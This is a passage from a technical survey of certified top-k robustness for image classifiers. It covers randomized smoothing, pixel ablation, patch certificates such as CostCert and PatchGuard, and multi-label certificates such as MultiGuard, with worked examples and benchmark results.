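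Bounds estimated from a sample often break the first condition because each includes a margin for error. The certificate is still valid, but the tightness theorem no longer applies to it. The one-probability formula also breaks the condition, since it gives every rival the bound 1 − p. Its radius is still the best possible when only p is known, because the k rivals might split the remaining probability equally, and the tightness theorem covers that case.

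### From counts to a certificate

The certificate again relies on estimates from a sample of noisy copies:

1. Fix the label, run the base model on n noisy copies of the image, and count the votes for every label.
2. Turn the counts into a lower bound p for the chosen label and upper bounds for its rivals.
3. For each t from 1 to k, set P_t to the sum of the t smallest bounds among the k strongest rivals, or to 1 − p if that is smaller.
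4. For each t, find the radius by binary search. No formula solves the equation when t is above 1, but one side falls and the other rises, so repeatedly halving an interval closes in on the solution. The search stops when the interval is narrower than 0.00001 and keeps the lower end.
5. Return the largest of the k radii if it is positive, and abstain otherwise.

Almost all the computation is in step 1, so certifying the top five takes no more model runs than certifying the top one, and the same counts can be used for every k. The procedure also doesn't need a pilot sample to find the top label, because the label is an input. When the procedure is used outside tests, however, someone would have to choose the label before looking at the counts, or draw a separate sample to choose it.

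The simpler of two options for step 2, BinoCP, computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the chosen label and gives every rival the bound 1 − p, which leads to the one-probability formula above. The other, SimuEM, computes a separate bound for every label, with the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 labels and a total permitted error of 0.001, each bound is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Jia and colleagues considered two less conservative statistical methods and rejected both. One requires an expected count of at least five for every label, which many ImageNet labels never reach. The other guarantees its confidence level only approximately.

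How much the choice matters depends on the image. Suppose the shopping catalogue has 1,000 products and the base model runs on 100,000 noisy copies. For the top two, SimuEM certifies the right shoe up to about 0.67σ, while BinoCP certifies only 0.16σ because it does not estimate how weak the third product is. If instead the chosen label gets all 100,000 votes, BinoCP certifies 4.49σ for the top three and SimuEM 4.31σ. Estimating the rivals separately doesn't help in this case, so SimuEM's correction only reduces the radius it can certify.

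The experiments of Jia and colleagues show the same pattern, with SimuEM doing better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) describes the same trade-off for top-1 certificates and reports that separate bounds did better in most of its experiments.

Even without the correction, the intervals are slightly wider than necessary. A vote count is a whole number, so a Clopper-Pearson interval generally has an error rate below the permitted one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that a randomized version has exactly the stated coverage, which makes it the tightest valid interval for a vote count.

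*LipNeXt* objects that smoothing needs far more noisy copies to lower its error rate. This is mostly a problem at the largest radii. For a label with 60,000 of 100,000 votes, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers p only from 0.595 to 0.593. For a label with all 100,000 votes, the same cut shrinks the certified radius by about 0.17σ. Jia and colleagues likewise found that the confidence level had little effect on certified top-k accuracy.

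A separate procedure produces the list. It takes the k + 1 labels with the most votes and tests whether the difference between each neighbouring pair could be due to chance. If any pair is too close, it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error, any list it returns contains exactly the smoothed model's top k labels. The tests include pairs inside the top k, so when k = 5 the procedure may abstain because the second and third labels are nearly tied, even though swapping them would leave the same five labels in the list. The guarantee covers only the image as submitted, not the list after an attack.

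### Results on CIFAR10 and ImageNet

Jia and colleagues tested the certificate on ImageNet and on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs with ten labels. They used the base models that Cohen and colleagues had already trained with Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR10. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5, and each image had 100,000 noisy copies and a permitted error of 0.001. SimuEM supplied the bounds. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the certified top-k accuracy was:

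| k | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 45.2% |
| 2 | – | 58.8% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 62.8% | – |

The ImageNet model certifies 16 percentage points more images for the top five than for the top one, with no new training. Its top-1 certificates alone would only have shown that its certified top-five accuracy was at least 46.6%. Much of the gain comes from the lower share of votes required: with the one-probability formula, the true label needs 84% of the votes for a top-1 certificate at this radius but only 51% for a top-five certificate (see the table of required probabilities). With SimuEM, a smaller share can be enough when the votes for the other labels are widely scattered.

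The CIFAR10 figures look stronger than they are because three labels picked at random from ten would include the true one 30% of the time. On ImageNet, five random labels out of a thousand would include it only 0.5% of the time. The advantage of a larger k also shrank on CIFAR10 as the radius grew, while on ImageNet it stayed about the same as it was without an attack.

The top-1 figure for ImageNet is slightly below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported at this radius, because they reported the best result from several noise levels and this experiment used only one level.

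Each certificate has up to a 0.001 probability of being wrong, so these percentages are approximate. Jia and colleagues give a formula that converts them into guaranteed minimums and call the difference negligible. For a test with 500 images, the formula would convert 62.8% to a minimum of 61.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

### Smoothing on ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

Later work has focused on improving the base models and reducing the computation needed for sampling. The usual baseline is Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising, which removes the noise from each noised copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it.

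Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace some of the method's remaining errors to the denoising step. The diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To reduce these errors, they search for the noise that most degrades the classifier's predictions after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

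A low noise level σ works better for small radii and a high one for large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses two smoothed models. One picks σ for each image, and the other classifies the image with that much noise. The proof requires that the attack can't change the chosen σ, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

The table gives certified top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The range for diffusion denoising comes from three groups that did not fine-tune the classifier. The fourth row is for the larger network of Lei and colleagues, which denoises and classifies in one step.

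| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising | 61–64% | 41–54% | 21–30% |
| Dual smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| One network for both steps | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the most confusing noise | 74% | 64% | 40% |

These rows are only roughly comparable because the groups used different classifiers, noise levels and test images. Those differences are enough to change the result for diffusion denoising by 13 points at radius 1.0. The top figures come from only 100 images. For comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on ordinary noise, which certified 59% at radius 1.0, five images fewer than their own method.

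Sun and colleagues measure their ImageNet gains against an earlier method that also varies the noise. In their table, diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, but it certifies nothing at 2.0.

The ImageNet tables in all three works cover only the first label. But the one-probability formula can convert top-1 results to top-five results, because the lower bound p can be calculated from a top-1 radius and a known σ. At σ = 0.5, every image with a top-1 certificate of radius r has a top-five certificate of radius r + 0.48. Sun and colleagues found that diffusion denoising at this noise level labelled 74.4% of images correctly with a positive radius, and 64.4% with a radius of at least 0.5. Its certified top-five accuracy is therefore at least 74.4% at radius 0.48 and 64.4% at radius 0.98, compared with 62.8% at radius 0.5 in 2020. The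 true accuracy may be higher, because the new figures leave out every image whose true label came second to fifth. The conversion doesn't work for dual smoothing, because the model that picks the noise level may limit the radius.

Sampling is still slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images by the standard method at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image on one GPU. Diffusion denoising takes longer. Lei and colleagues measured just under four minutes per image with 10,000 noisy copies, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 25.6 minutes in its own comparison. Lei and colleagues' smaller network takes six seconds for 10,000 copies and certifies 45.2% of images at radius 1.0.

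A top-k certificate needs a distribution over all the labels. Two of the 2026 methods estimate one without the usual sampling, but both use it to certify only the first label. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the distribution and then calibrates the resulting radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates the distribution from a single run of the model, by treating the network's features as a linear function of the noise near the image, and then samples from it. The confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the error in the linear approximation, which could be considerable at the large amounts of noise that smoothing uses. An ordinary smoothing certificate doesn't use this approximation.

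The closest recent work to a top-k result comes from matching images with text. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the feature vectors of noisy copies of an image instead of counting labels. It proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the features before and after an attack, and derives a radius within which the best-matching caption stays first. The paper names top-k retrieval as a possible application of a more general bound, but its radius is for the first match.

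### What can still change inside the radius

The top-k certificate guarantees that one label stays in the top k, but not its rank or which other labels are there with it. In the previous section's example with labels A, B and C, A is certified to stay in the top two under perturbations of up to 0.68σ. The certificate doesn't rule out that a perturbation of 0.5σ puts B above A, or leaves A and C as the top two.

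Certified top-k accuracy has the same limitation, because it counts an image as a success wherever the true label falls in the top k. The 62.8% for ImageNet includes images on which an attacker might move the true label from first place to fifth. A program that accepts any of the five labels would still find the right one, but a person who reads only the first two might miss it.

Jia and colleagues left certifying a top-k ranking to future work. They also left open which kind of noise gives the largest radius, and what the tight radius is when the size of the change is measured in other ways, such as l-infinity or l1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels).

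## Keeping a label in the top k when a few pixels or a patch are rewritten

The l2 top-k theorem protects a label against small changes spread over the whole image. It is a poor fit for an attacker who changes only a few pixels but can set them to any value. Certificates against this attacker use copies of the image with most of it hidden, and count how many of those copies the attacker can affect.

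### Hiding pixels at random

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, replaced noise with random ablation, which keeps a random selection of an image's pixels and blanks out the rest. The base model labels many ablated copies of the image, and the smoothed model ranks the labels by how often they come up.

A blank must differ from every colour, or the network would confuse hidden areas with black or grey ones. Levine and Feizi therefore give the network each brightness s together with 1 − s, and encode a blank as two zeros, which no brightness can produce. They also train the base model on ablated images. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the smoothed model classified about 97% of images correctly when each copy kept 45 pixels, and about 32% when each kept 5.

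Suppose each copy keeps e of the image's d pixels and the attacker rewrites r of them. The chance that a copy keeps at least one rewritten pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. If a copy keeps none of the rewritten pixels, it is identical to the copy that the original image would have given, and so is the base model's answer. Only the remaining share of copies, Δ, can change their votes. No label probability can therefore rise or fall by more than Δ, whatever the attacker writes.

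An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 50,176 pixels. If each copy keeps 1,000 of them, Δ is 2.0% for one rewritten pixel, 9.6% for five and 18.2% for ten. A label stays first if its probability exceeds one half by more than Δ. With this rule, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 16 pixels on ImageNet. A method from the same year that used random noise instead of ablation certified a median of one pixel.

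### The theorem for k labels

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the certificate to lists. As in the l2 theorem, p is a lower bound on the label's probability, and P_t is the sum of the t smallest upper bounds among its k strongest rivals. The label stays in the top k, whichever r pixels the attacker rewrites, if

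p − Δ > min over t = 1, …, k of (P_t + Δ) / t.

The label can lose at most Δ. Any t rivals can together gain at most Δ, because each copy with a rewritten pixel still casts only one vote. The weakest of the t rivals gets no more than their average. The certified radius is the largest whole number r for which the inequality holds.

Suppose a label has probability 0.60, two rivals have 0.20 each, and 1,000 pixels are kept. Comparing the label with each rival separately certifies it in the top two against 11 rewritten pixels. Requiring the two rivals to share their gains raises this to 15. In the shopping app, the right shoe has probability 0.40, the wrong shoe 0.45 and every other product at most 0.05. Comparing the right shoe with a single weak rival again gives the better bound, certifying it in the top two against 9 rewritten pixels, while averaging over two rivals certifies it against only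 5.

If p is the only known probability, the rivals share at most 1 − p, and the condition simplifies to

p > 1/(k + 1) + Δ.

The table shows what this means for ImageNet with 1,000 pixels kept.

| k | p needed against 5 pixels | Pixels certified for p = 0.60 | Pixels certified when p is almost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 21 | 68 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 28 | 88 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 35 | 118 |

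The last column gives the maximum number of rewritten pixels that a certificate can cover. Beyond 34 pixels, more than half of the copies contain a rewritten pixel, so no label can have a top-1 certificate, however clear the image is. Keeping fewer pixels in each copy raises this limit but makes the base model less accurate.

### Why the radius is only "almost" tight

For k = 1, the certified radius is the largest that can be proved from the same bounds without knowing more about the base model. For k above 1, it may be one pixel smaller than the largest. Both results need conditions on the bounds like those in the l2 case.

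The gap between the certified radius and the best possible one comes from dividing votes among several rivals. In the worst case, the base model predicts the label for every copy that keeps one of the pixels about to change. After the attack, those copies all go to the rivals, split so that the weakest rival gets as many votes as possible. With Gaussian noise, the proof can divide the space in any proportions. Ablation produces a finite number of equally likely copies, which may not divide evenly, so a rival can end up a fraction of a copy short. Letting the attacker rewrite one more pixel changes at least one more copy, which is enough to make up that fraction, so the best possible radius is at most one pixel larger than the certified one.

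Each label probability is a share of whole copies, so it must be a multiple of 1/C(d, e). The bounds can also be rounded to such multiples, which gives a small improvement. There are so many possible copies that Jia and colleagues found a negligible difference from Levine and Feizi's top-1 radius on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy against five pixels

For the main experiment, Jia and colleagues used 500 ImageNet test images and a ResNet-50 trained on ablated images. They made 100,000 ablated copies of each test image, keeping 1,000 pixels in each copy. They computed the bounds with SimuEM, with a permitted error of 0.001 per image. The final column shows the earlier l2 top-k certificate converted into a number of pixels, using the best of five noise levels.

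| Pixels rewritten | Certified top-1 accuracy | Certified top-3 accuracy | Top-3, converted from l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 74.0% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |

For 346 of the 500 photographs (69.2%), the true label provably stays in the top three predictions when an attacker changes any five pixels to any values. With a sample of this size, the percentage for all of ImageNet could be about four points higher or lower.

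The conversion does badly because it must cover the case where every rewritten pixel changes as much as possible. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, an l2 size of √3, so covering five pixels takes an l2 radius of √15, or about 3.87. At the largest σ in the comparison, 1.0, the top-1 radius is at most about 3.8, so the converted top-1 accuracy was exactly zero.

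Raising the number of rewritten pixels from one to five lowered top-3 accuracy by less than five points on ImageNet but by more than ten on CIFAR10, from 88.6% to 78.0%. A CIFAR10 image has only 1,024 pixels and each copy kept 50 of them, so at least one of the five rewritten pixels appeared in 22% of the copies, compared with 9.6% on ImageNet.

The proof does not require the input to be an image. Jia and colleagues also applied it to ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes stored as point clouds, keeping 16 points in each copy. Against an attacker who modifies 50 points, the certified accuracy was 57.0% for the top label and 77.5% for the top three.

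Random ablation gives no protection against a patch such as a sticker. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, or 2% of an ImageNet photograph. If each ablated copy keeps 1,000 pixels at random, only about one copy in a billion will contain none of the patch. However, the rewritten pixels are all in one place, which gives the defender an advantage.

### Voting over strips of the image

If each vote depends on a small, connected part of the image, a patch can change only the votes from parts it overlaps. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) built a general defence on this principle. One version gives the base model only a narrow vertical strip of the image and repeats this for every position of the strip. Each prediction counts as one vote for a label, and the labels with the most votes form the top-k list.

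With strips 19 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels across yields 224 copies, counting strips that wrap around the edge. A patch m pixels wide touches m + 18 of them, so the attack budget is m + 18, the most votes the attacker may control. The base model labels every copy rather than a sample, so the certificate is certain, without the 0.1% chance of error that comes with sampling.

A patch that covers 1% of the image touches 41 of the 224 copies, so the budget is 18% of the votes. The budget depends only on the patch's width, so a certificate against a square of 32 by 32 pixels also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. But a banner 144 pixels wide and 16 high touches 162 copies. PatchGuard's other version, which uses small square regions, is much less sensitive to the patch's shape. For nine rectangles of roughly the same area, its certified top-1 accuracy on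 ImageNet stayed between 11.7% and 15.3%.

### Spending the same votes twice

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and precise patch robustness certification for deep learning models*, found that existing top-k certificates for patches greatly overestimate the attacker's votes. Their method, CostCert, relies on clean votes, which come from copies of the image that a patch in a given position does not touch.

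In their example, the base model labels 17 partly hidden copies of a photograph of a panda, giving 9 votes to Panda, 4 to Dog and 4 to Cat. A patch can touch at most three copies. Suppose it touches three that voted for Panda. The untouched copies then give 6 votes to Panda, 4 to Dog and 4 to Cat, and the attacker can assign the other three votes to any labels.

The pairwise method compares Panda with one rival at a time. Dog could get all three votes and reach 7, which beats Panda's 6, and Cat could do the same. Since either rival might overtake Panda, the method counts both as ahead and certifies Panda only for the top three, which guarantees nothing because there are only three labels.

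The attacker would need six votes to bring both rivals to 7. Even tying both with Panda would take four votes, two for Dog and two for Cat, and the attacker has only three. At most one rival can catch up, so Panda provably stays in the top two. Panda isn't certified for first place, because two votes are enough for one rival to tie.

PatchGuard's full method adds a masking step to this pairwise comparison. For each label, it finds the window of neighbouring votes that supports the label most and deletes it. If an attacker puts more votes for a wrong label under the patch than any other window contains, the mask deletes them, and otherwise it deletes at least as many somewhere else. Either way, the wrong label ends up with no more than its clean votes. However, the true label may lose votes twice, first to the patch and then to the mask. If three of Panda's six clean votes lie close together,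 masking leaves it with three, which is fewer than Dog's or Cat's four. PatchGuard then also certifies Panda only for the top three.

### The cost of pushing a label out

For a given patch position, let v be the true label's clean votes and v_1, …, v_k the clean votes of the k rivals that have the most. The cost of pushing the true label out of the top k is

C_k = max(0, v − v_1) + max(0, v − v_2) + … + max(0, v − v_k).

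Rivals that already have at least v clean votes cost the attacker nothing. CostCert certifies the label for the top k if C_k is larger than the attack budget at every possible patch position. The argument is short:

1. The attacker can't change a clean vote, so the true label always keeps at least v votes.
2. To leave the top k, the label needs k rivals to reach v or more. Ties count against it, since the certificate does not assume any particular way of breaking them.
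3. A rival with v_i clean votes needs at least v − v_i more to get there. The cheapest k rivals to promote are those with the most clean votes, so the attacker has to supply at least C_k votes in total.
4. Each copy under the patch casts exactly one vote. If C_k exceeds the number of copies that a patch can touch, the attacker can't supply enough.

This replaces a search through every way of distributing the votes. For a patch 32 pixels wide on ImageNet, there are about 10^86 ways to divide 50 votes among 999 wrong labels. After collecting the votes, Zhou and colleagues needed 1,048 seconds to analyse all 50,000 validation images.

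CostCert also provably certifies every image that the pairwise method without masking can certify. Vote counts alone leave little room to improve on it, because if a patch position can reach as many votes as the attack needs, an attacker free to choose those votes could bring k rivals level with the true label. The certificate does not test whether any real patch could make the base model vote that way.

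The difference can be large when the catalogue is large. Suppose the shopping app runs the base model on 224 strips of a customer's photo. The wrong shoe gets 100 votes, the right shoe 90, a boot 12, a sandal 12, and ten other products one each. Someone has put a sticker in the scene that is 32 pixels wide in the photo and touches 50 of the strips. At worst, all 50 had voted for the right shoe, which leaves it with 40 clean votes. The pairwise method allows every other product in the catalogue 50 extra votes, so even a product with no votes could pass 40, and the method can't certify the right shoe for any useful k. CostCert makes the products share the 50 votes. The wrong shoe is already ahead without any of them, but the boot and the sandal would need 28 each, or 56 in total. The right shoe therefore stays in the top three wherever the sticker is, though not necessarily in the top two,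 because promoting the boot alone takes only 28 votes.

### CostCert and PatchGuard on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the same network, a vision transformer fine-tuned on images reduced to 19-pixel strips. They wrote PatchGuard's top-k analysis themselves because its code was not public. The table gives certified top-k accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch.

| Patch area | k | CostCert | PatchGuard | PatchGuard without masking |
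|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 46.1% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| 2% | 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 3% | 1 | 37.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| 1% | 5 | 69.6% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| 2% | 5 | 66.4% | 62.2% | 52.1% |
| 3% | 5 | 64.0% | 58.3% | 47.2% |

For the top label (k = 1), PatchGuard leads CostCert by two or three points because of its mask. Without masking, PatchGuard certifies exactly the same images as CostCert, since the attacker needs to promote only one rival and the pairwise method doesn't count any vote twice. The mask lowers top-1 accuracy by one to two points when there is no attack.

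For the top two, CostCert matched PatchGuard against the smallest patch and did slightly better against the others. Its lead grew with k and patch size, since both increase the number of votes that the pairwise method counts more than once. The pattern was the same on CIFAR100, a benchmark of small photographs with 100 labels, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Against a patch covering 2.4% of a traffic sign image, CostCert certified 66.8% for the top five and PatchGuard 58.4%.

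The network that the defenses share also affects certified accuracy a lot. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues reported a certified top-5 accuracy of 54.8% for PatchGuard against a 1% patch, using a network that processes regions of 17 by 17 pixels. PatchGuard's analysis gives 66.5% on the newer network. That gain of 11.7 points is larger than the further gain from replacing PatchGuard with CostCert on the newer network.

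### A patch 96 pixels wide

A square patch 96 pixels wide covers about 18% of the image and touches 114 of the 224 copies. At that size, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was zero on all three datasets for lists of five and ten labels. CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of the images, depending on the dataset and list length.

The base model labelled all 224 strips correctly on 2,365 of the ImageNet photographs, including one of a boathouse. With the patch in place, the true label has 110 clean votes and every rival has none. The pairwise method allows each rival up to 114 votes, so all 999 might overtake the true label, and the method certifies it only for the top 1,000. But the attacker has only 114 votes in total and would need 109,890 to bring every rival up to 110. Masking doesn't help either, because it can delete all of the true label's remaining votes. CostCert certifies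 the label for the top two, because promoting two rivals would take 220 votes.

Certificates for less clear images weaken more gradually as the patch grows. All three methods certified a photograph of a marmot for the top 1 against a patch 16 pixels wide. At 48 pixels, CostCert certified it for the top 4, PatchGuard for the top 7, and PatchGuard without masking only for the top 1,000. At 80 pixels, CostCert certified it for the top 11, and neither version of PatchGuard gave a useful certificate.

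PatchGuard's collapse is partly due to cutting the image into full-height strips, since a 96-pixel patch touches over half of them. In the version that uses small square regions, such a patch affects 196 of 676 regions, or 29%. That version still certified 50.7% top-1 accuracy against a 96-pixel patch on ImageNette, an easier ten-label subset of ImageNet. No one has published CostCert results for a network that uses small square regions.

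At this size, a certificate is also limited by how much of the object remains visible. Xiang and colleagues show photographs in which a block of 96 by 96 pixels covers the whole object, so even a person could hardly name it. A model that still ranks the true label highly must be relying on the surroundings.

### Why PatchCleanser doesn't extend to longer lists

The strongest certificates for a single label come from a different approach. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover part of the image with a mask and show the rest to an ordinary classifier. The masks are large enough, and numerous enough, that at least one of them hides the entire patch wherever it is. The difficulty is knowing which one, and PatchCleanser solves it with two rounds:

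1. Apply every mask in turn. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each prediction that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every possible second mask. If all the resulting predictions agree with it, return that label. If no label passes, return the majority label.

The proof applies to images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, every second-round prediction is the true label because the patch stays hidden. If the first mask misses the patch and the classifier predicts a wrong label, one of the second masks will hide the patch and the prediction will change to the true label. PatchCleanser rejects the wrong label because the two predictions disagree.

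That last step works only because just one label can be first. A top-five list has room for the true label and four others, so on the image with the patch hidden, a wrong label may appear beside the true one without contradiction. Requiring identical lists would not be practical either, because masking part of a photograph easily changes the third or fourth label. Zhou and colleagues also consider masking methods hard to extend beyond the first label, and left them out of their comparison.

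Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of images for the top label. A system that put that label first and filled the other places from any other ranking would have a certified top-k accuracy of at least 62.1% for every k. CostCert reaches 59.4% for the top three and 63.6% for the top four at this patch size, so it exceeds that bound only when the list has at least four labels. The two methods were tested on different networks, and PatchCleanser needs the largest possible patch size to classify an image, whereas CostCert needs it only for the certificate. Even so, a good top-1 certificate may be the better choice for short lists.

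### Patch certificates since CostCert

Recent work has mostly focused on masking, and therefore on certifying only the first label. *CertMask* (2025) chooses its masks so that the computation needed for certification grows linearly with their number. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested 2,000 traffic sign images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of them with an ordinary ResNet-50, because the network had never seen masked signs. Training on masked images raised this to 60.0%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by 2.4 points. On the same dataset, with a patch of the same relative size, CostCert certified 56.3% for the top three, so here too the top-1 certificate does better.

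*PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that may assign several labels to one image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which shares authors with CostCert, proves that a system will raise an alarm when a patch is present. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of the right label, because an attacker can keep setting off the alarm.

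A certificate normally starts from a clean test image with a known label, but a system in use has neither. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues say that they don't aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. *MRCert* (2026) is about certifying images that may already contain a patch. CostCert's vote count partly solves this problem for top-k lists. Suppose a label passes CostCert's test on the received image at every patch position. At the patch's real position, the clean votes are the same with and without the patch, so the label must also have been in the top k of the original image, even though no one has seen that image. The votes don't determine whether the label is correct.

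## Keeping several correct items in the list: multi-label images and recommendations

The top-k certificates for small changes, rewritten pixels and patches each protect one label. But a street photograph may show a dog, a bicycle and a person, and a film site may offer dozens of films a user would enjoy. One could certify each correct item separately and count how many pass. This count is a valid lower bound on how many correct items stay in the list, but often a weak one.

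Suppose an image's three correct labels, "dog", "bicycle" and "person", each have a label probability of 0.30, the incorrect label "cat" has 0.10, and the system returns two labels. None of the correct labels is guaranteed a place, because the other two may fill both. The count of guaranteed labels is therefore zero, even though both returned labels will be correct unless "cat" overtakes two of the three.

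Separate certificates also assume the worst case for every label at once. But the attacker can use only one perturbation, and the one that hurts "dog" most is usually not the one that hurts "bicycle" most.

### MultiGuard

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) gave the first certificate for images with several true labels. It uses Gaussian noise, as in ordinary randomized smoothing, but the base model outputs k′ labels for each noisy copy instead of one. A label's probability is the chance that it is among those k′ labels, so the label probabilities sum to k′. The smoothed model returns the k labels with the largest probabilities. For a given l2 size R, the certificate gives a number e such that at least e of the true labels are among the k returned labels under every perturbation of size at most R.

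The proof works backwards from a failure. Let d be the number of true labels.

1. If fewer than e true labels are in the top k, at least d − e + 1 true labels are outside it and at least k − e + 1 wrong labels are inside. Each of those wrong labels must be at least as probable as each of those true ones.
2. It is therefore enough to show that, for any two groups of these sizes, the strongest true label stays ahead of the weakest wrong one.
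3. The half-space argument bounds each label on its own, as before.
4. It also bounds groups. Take u true labels whose probabilities add up to P. A noisy copy can receive at most k′ of them, so P/k′ lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like a single probability. After the attack, the group still has a total of at least k′Φ(Φ⁻¹(P/k′) − R/σ), and its strongest member has at least 1/u of that.
5. In the same way, v wrong labels have a total of at most k′Φ(Φ⁻¹(P/k′) + R/σ), where P is now their own sum, and the weakest has at most 1/v of that.
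6. The attacker's best choice is the weakest true labels and the strongest wrong ones, so only those groups need checking. A binary search finds the largest e that passes.

With one true label and k′ = 1, this reduces to the single-label top-k theorem. That theorem already bounded the wrong labels' gains jointly, and MultiGuard also bounds the true labels' losses jointly. In the street photograph, it guarantees that both returned labels are correct for perturbations up to 0.47σ, although no individual label has any guarantee. Unlike the single-label theorem, MultiGuard comes without a proof that its guarantee is the best possible.

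### Two true labels and two places

Suppose a photograph has two true labels, "dog" and "bicycle", at 0.40 each, and two wrong ones, "cat" and "bus", at 0.10 each. The system again returns two labels, and k′ is 1.

| l2 size of the perturbation | Each true label, at least | Stronger true label, at least | Each wrong label, at most | Weaker wrong label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
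| 0.51σ | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.70σ | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.84σ | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Both true labels stay in the list for perturbations up to 0.51σ. Beyond that, either one may drop out, so certifying each label separately guarantees nothing. But both can drop out only if "cat" and "bus" both overtake them, and the group bounds rule this out up to 0.84σ, so at least one true label is guaranteed to stay in the list for perturbations between 0.51σ and 0.84σ.

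An attacker can still do a lot of damage in that range. At 0.60σ, the answer may be "bicycle" and "cat" for one base model and "dog" and "cat" for another with the same label probabilities. Just below 0.84σ, a wrong label can even come first, because for some base model "cat" reaches 0.33 while "dog" and "bicycle" have 0.25 each.

### Certified precision and recall

Jia and colleagues tested MultiGuard on 500 photographs from VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. They used noise with σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies per photograph and a permitted error of 0.001. The base model output one label for each noisy copy, and the smoothed model output three labels for each photograph.

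Certified precision is the share of the k places that provably hold true labels, e/k. Certified recall is the share of the true labels that provably stay in the list, e/d. The F1 score, 2e/(d + k), combines the two. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the averages were:

| Certificate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| Each true label certified separately | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
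| MultiGuard without the group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |

The precision figures mean that, on average, 0.94 true labels per photograph provably stay in the list, compared with 0.73 for separate certificates. Precision is limited here because a photograph with only one true label cannot score above 33% with a three-place list. All of MultiGuard's advantage comes from the group bounds. Without them, it does slightly worse than separate certificates, which already account for rival labels having to share probability.

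MultiGuard also did better than separate certificates on MS-COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, and NUS-WIDE, a set of Flickr photographs with 81 labels. On both datasets, the base model output three labels per copy and the smoothed model output ten. When the base model output more labels, results without an attack improved, but the certified results fell faster as the radius grew, because the attacker could choose more labels in each affected copy.

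### Several labels and one patch

Considering labels together can also give a stronger guarantee against a patch. *PatchDEMUX* treats an image with several labels as a series of yes-or-no questions, one per label, and certifies each answer. The labels don't compete for a fixed number of slots, but the patch can only be in one location at a time, so it may not be able to change every vulnerable answer at once.

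Suppose "dog", "bicycle" and "people" all fail their separate certificates. "Dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and "people" only to one near the top. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one label survives. To find how many labels are guaranteed to survive, the method counts the vulnerable labels at every patch position and takes the highest count as the most the attacker can remove.

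On about 41,000 MS-COCO images, with a patch covering up to 2% of the image, this raised certified average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) from 41.8% to 44.9%. Average precision without an attack was 85.3%. At a certified recall of 50%, certified precision rose from 51.0% to 56.0%.

### When the attacker adds users

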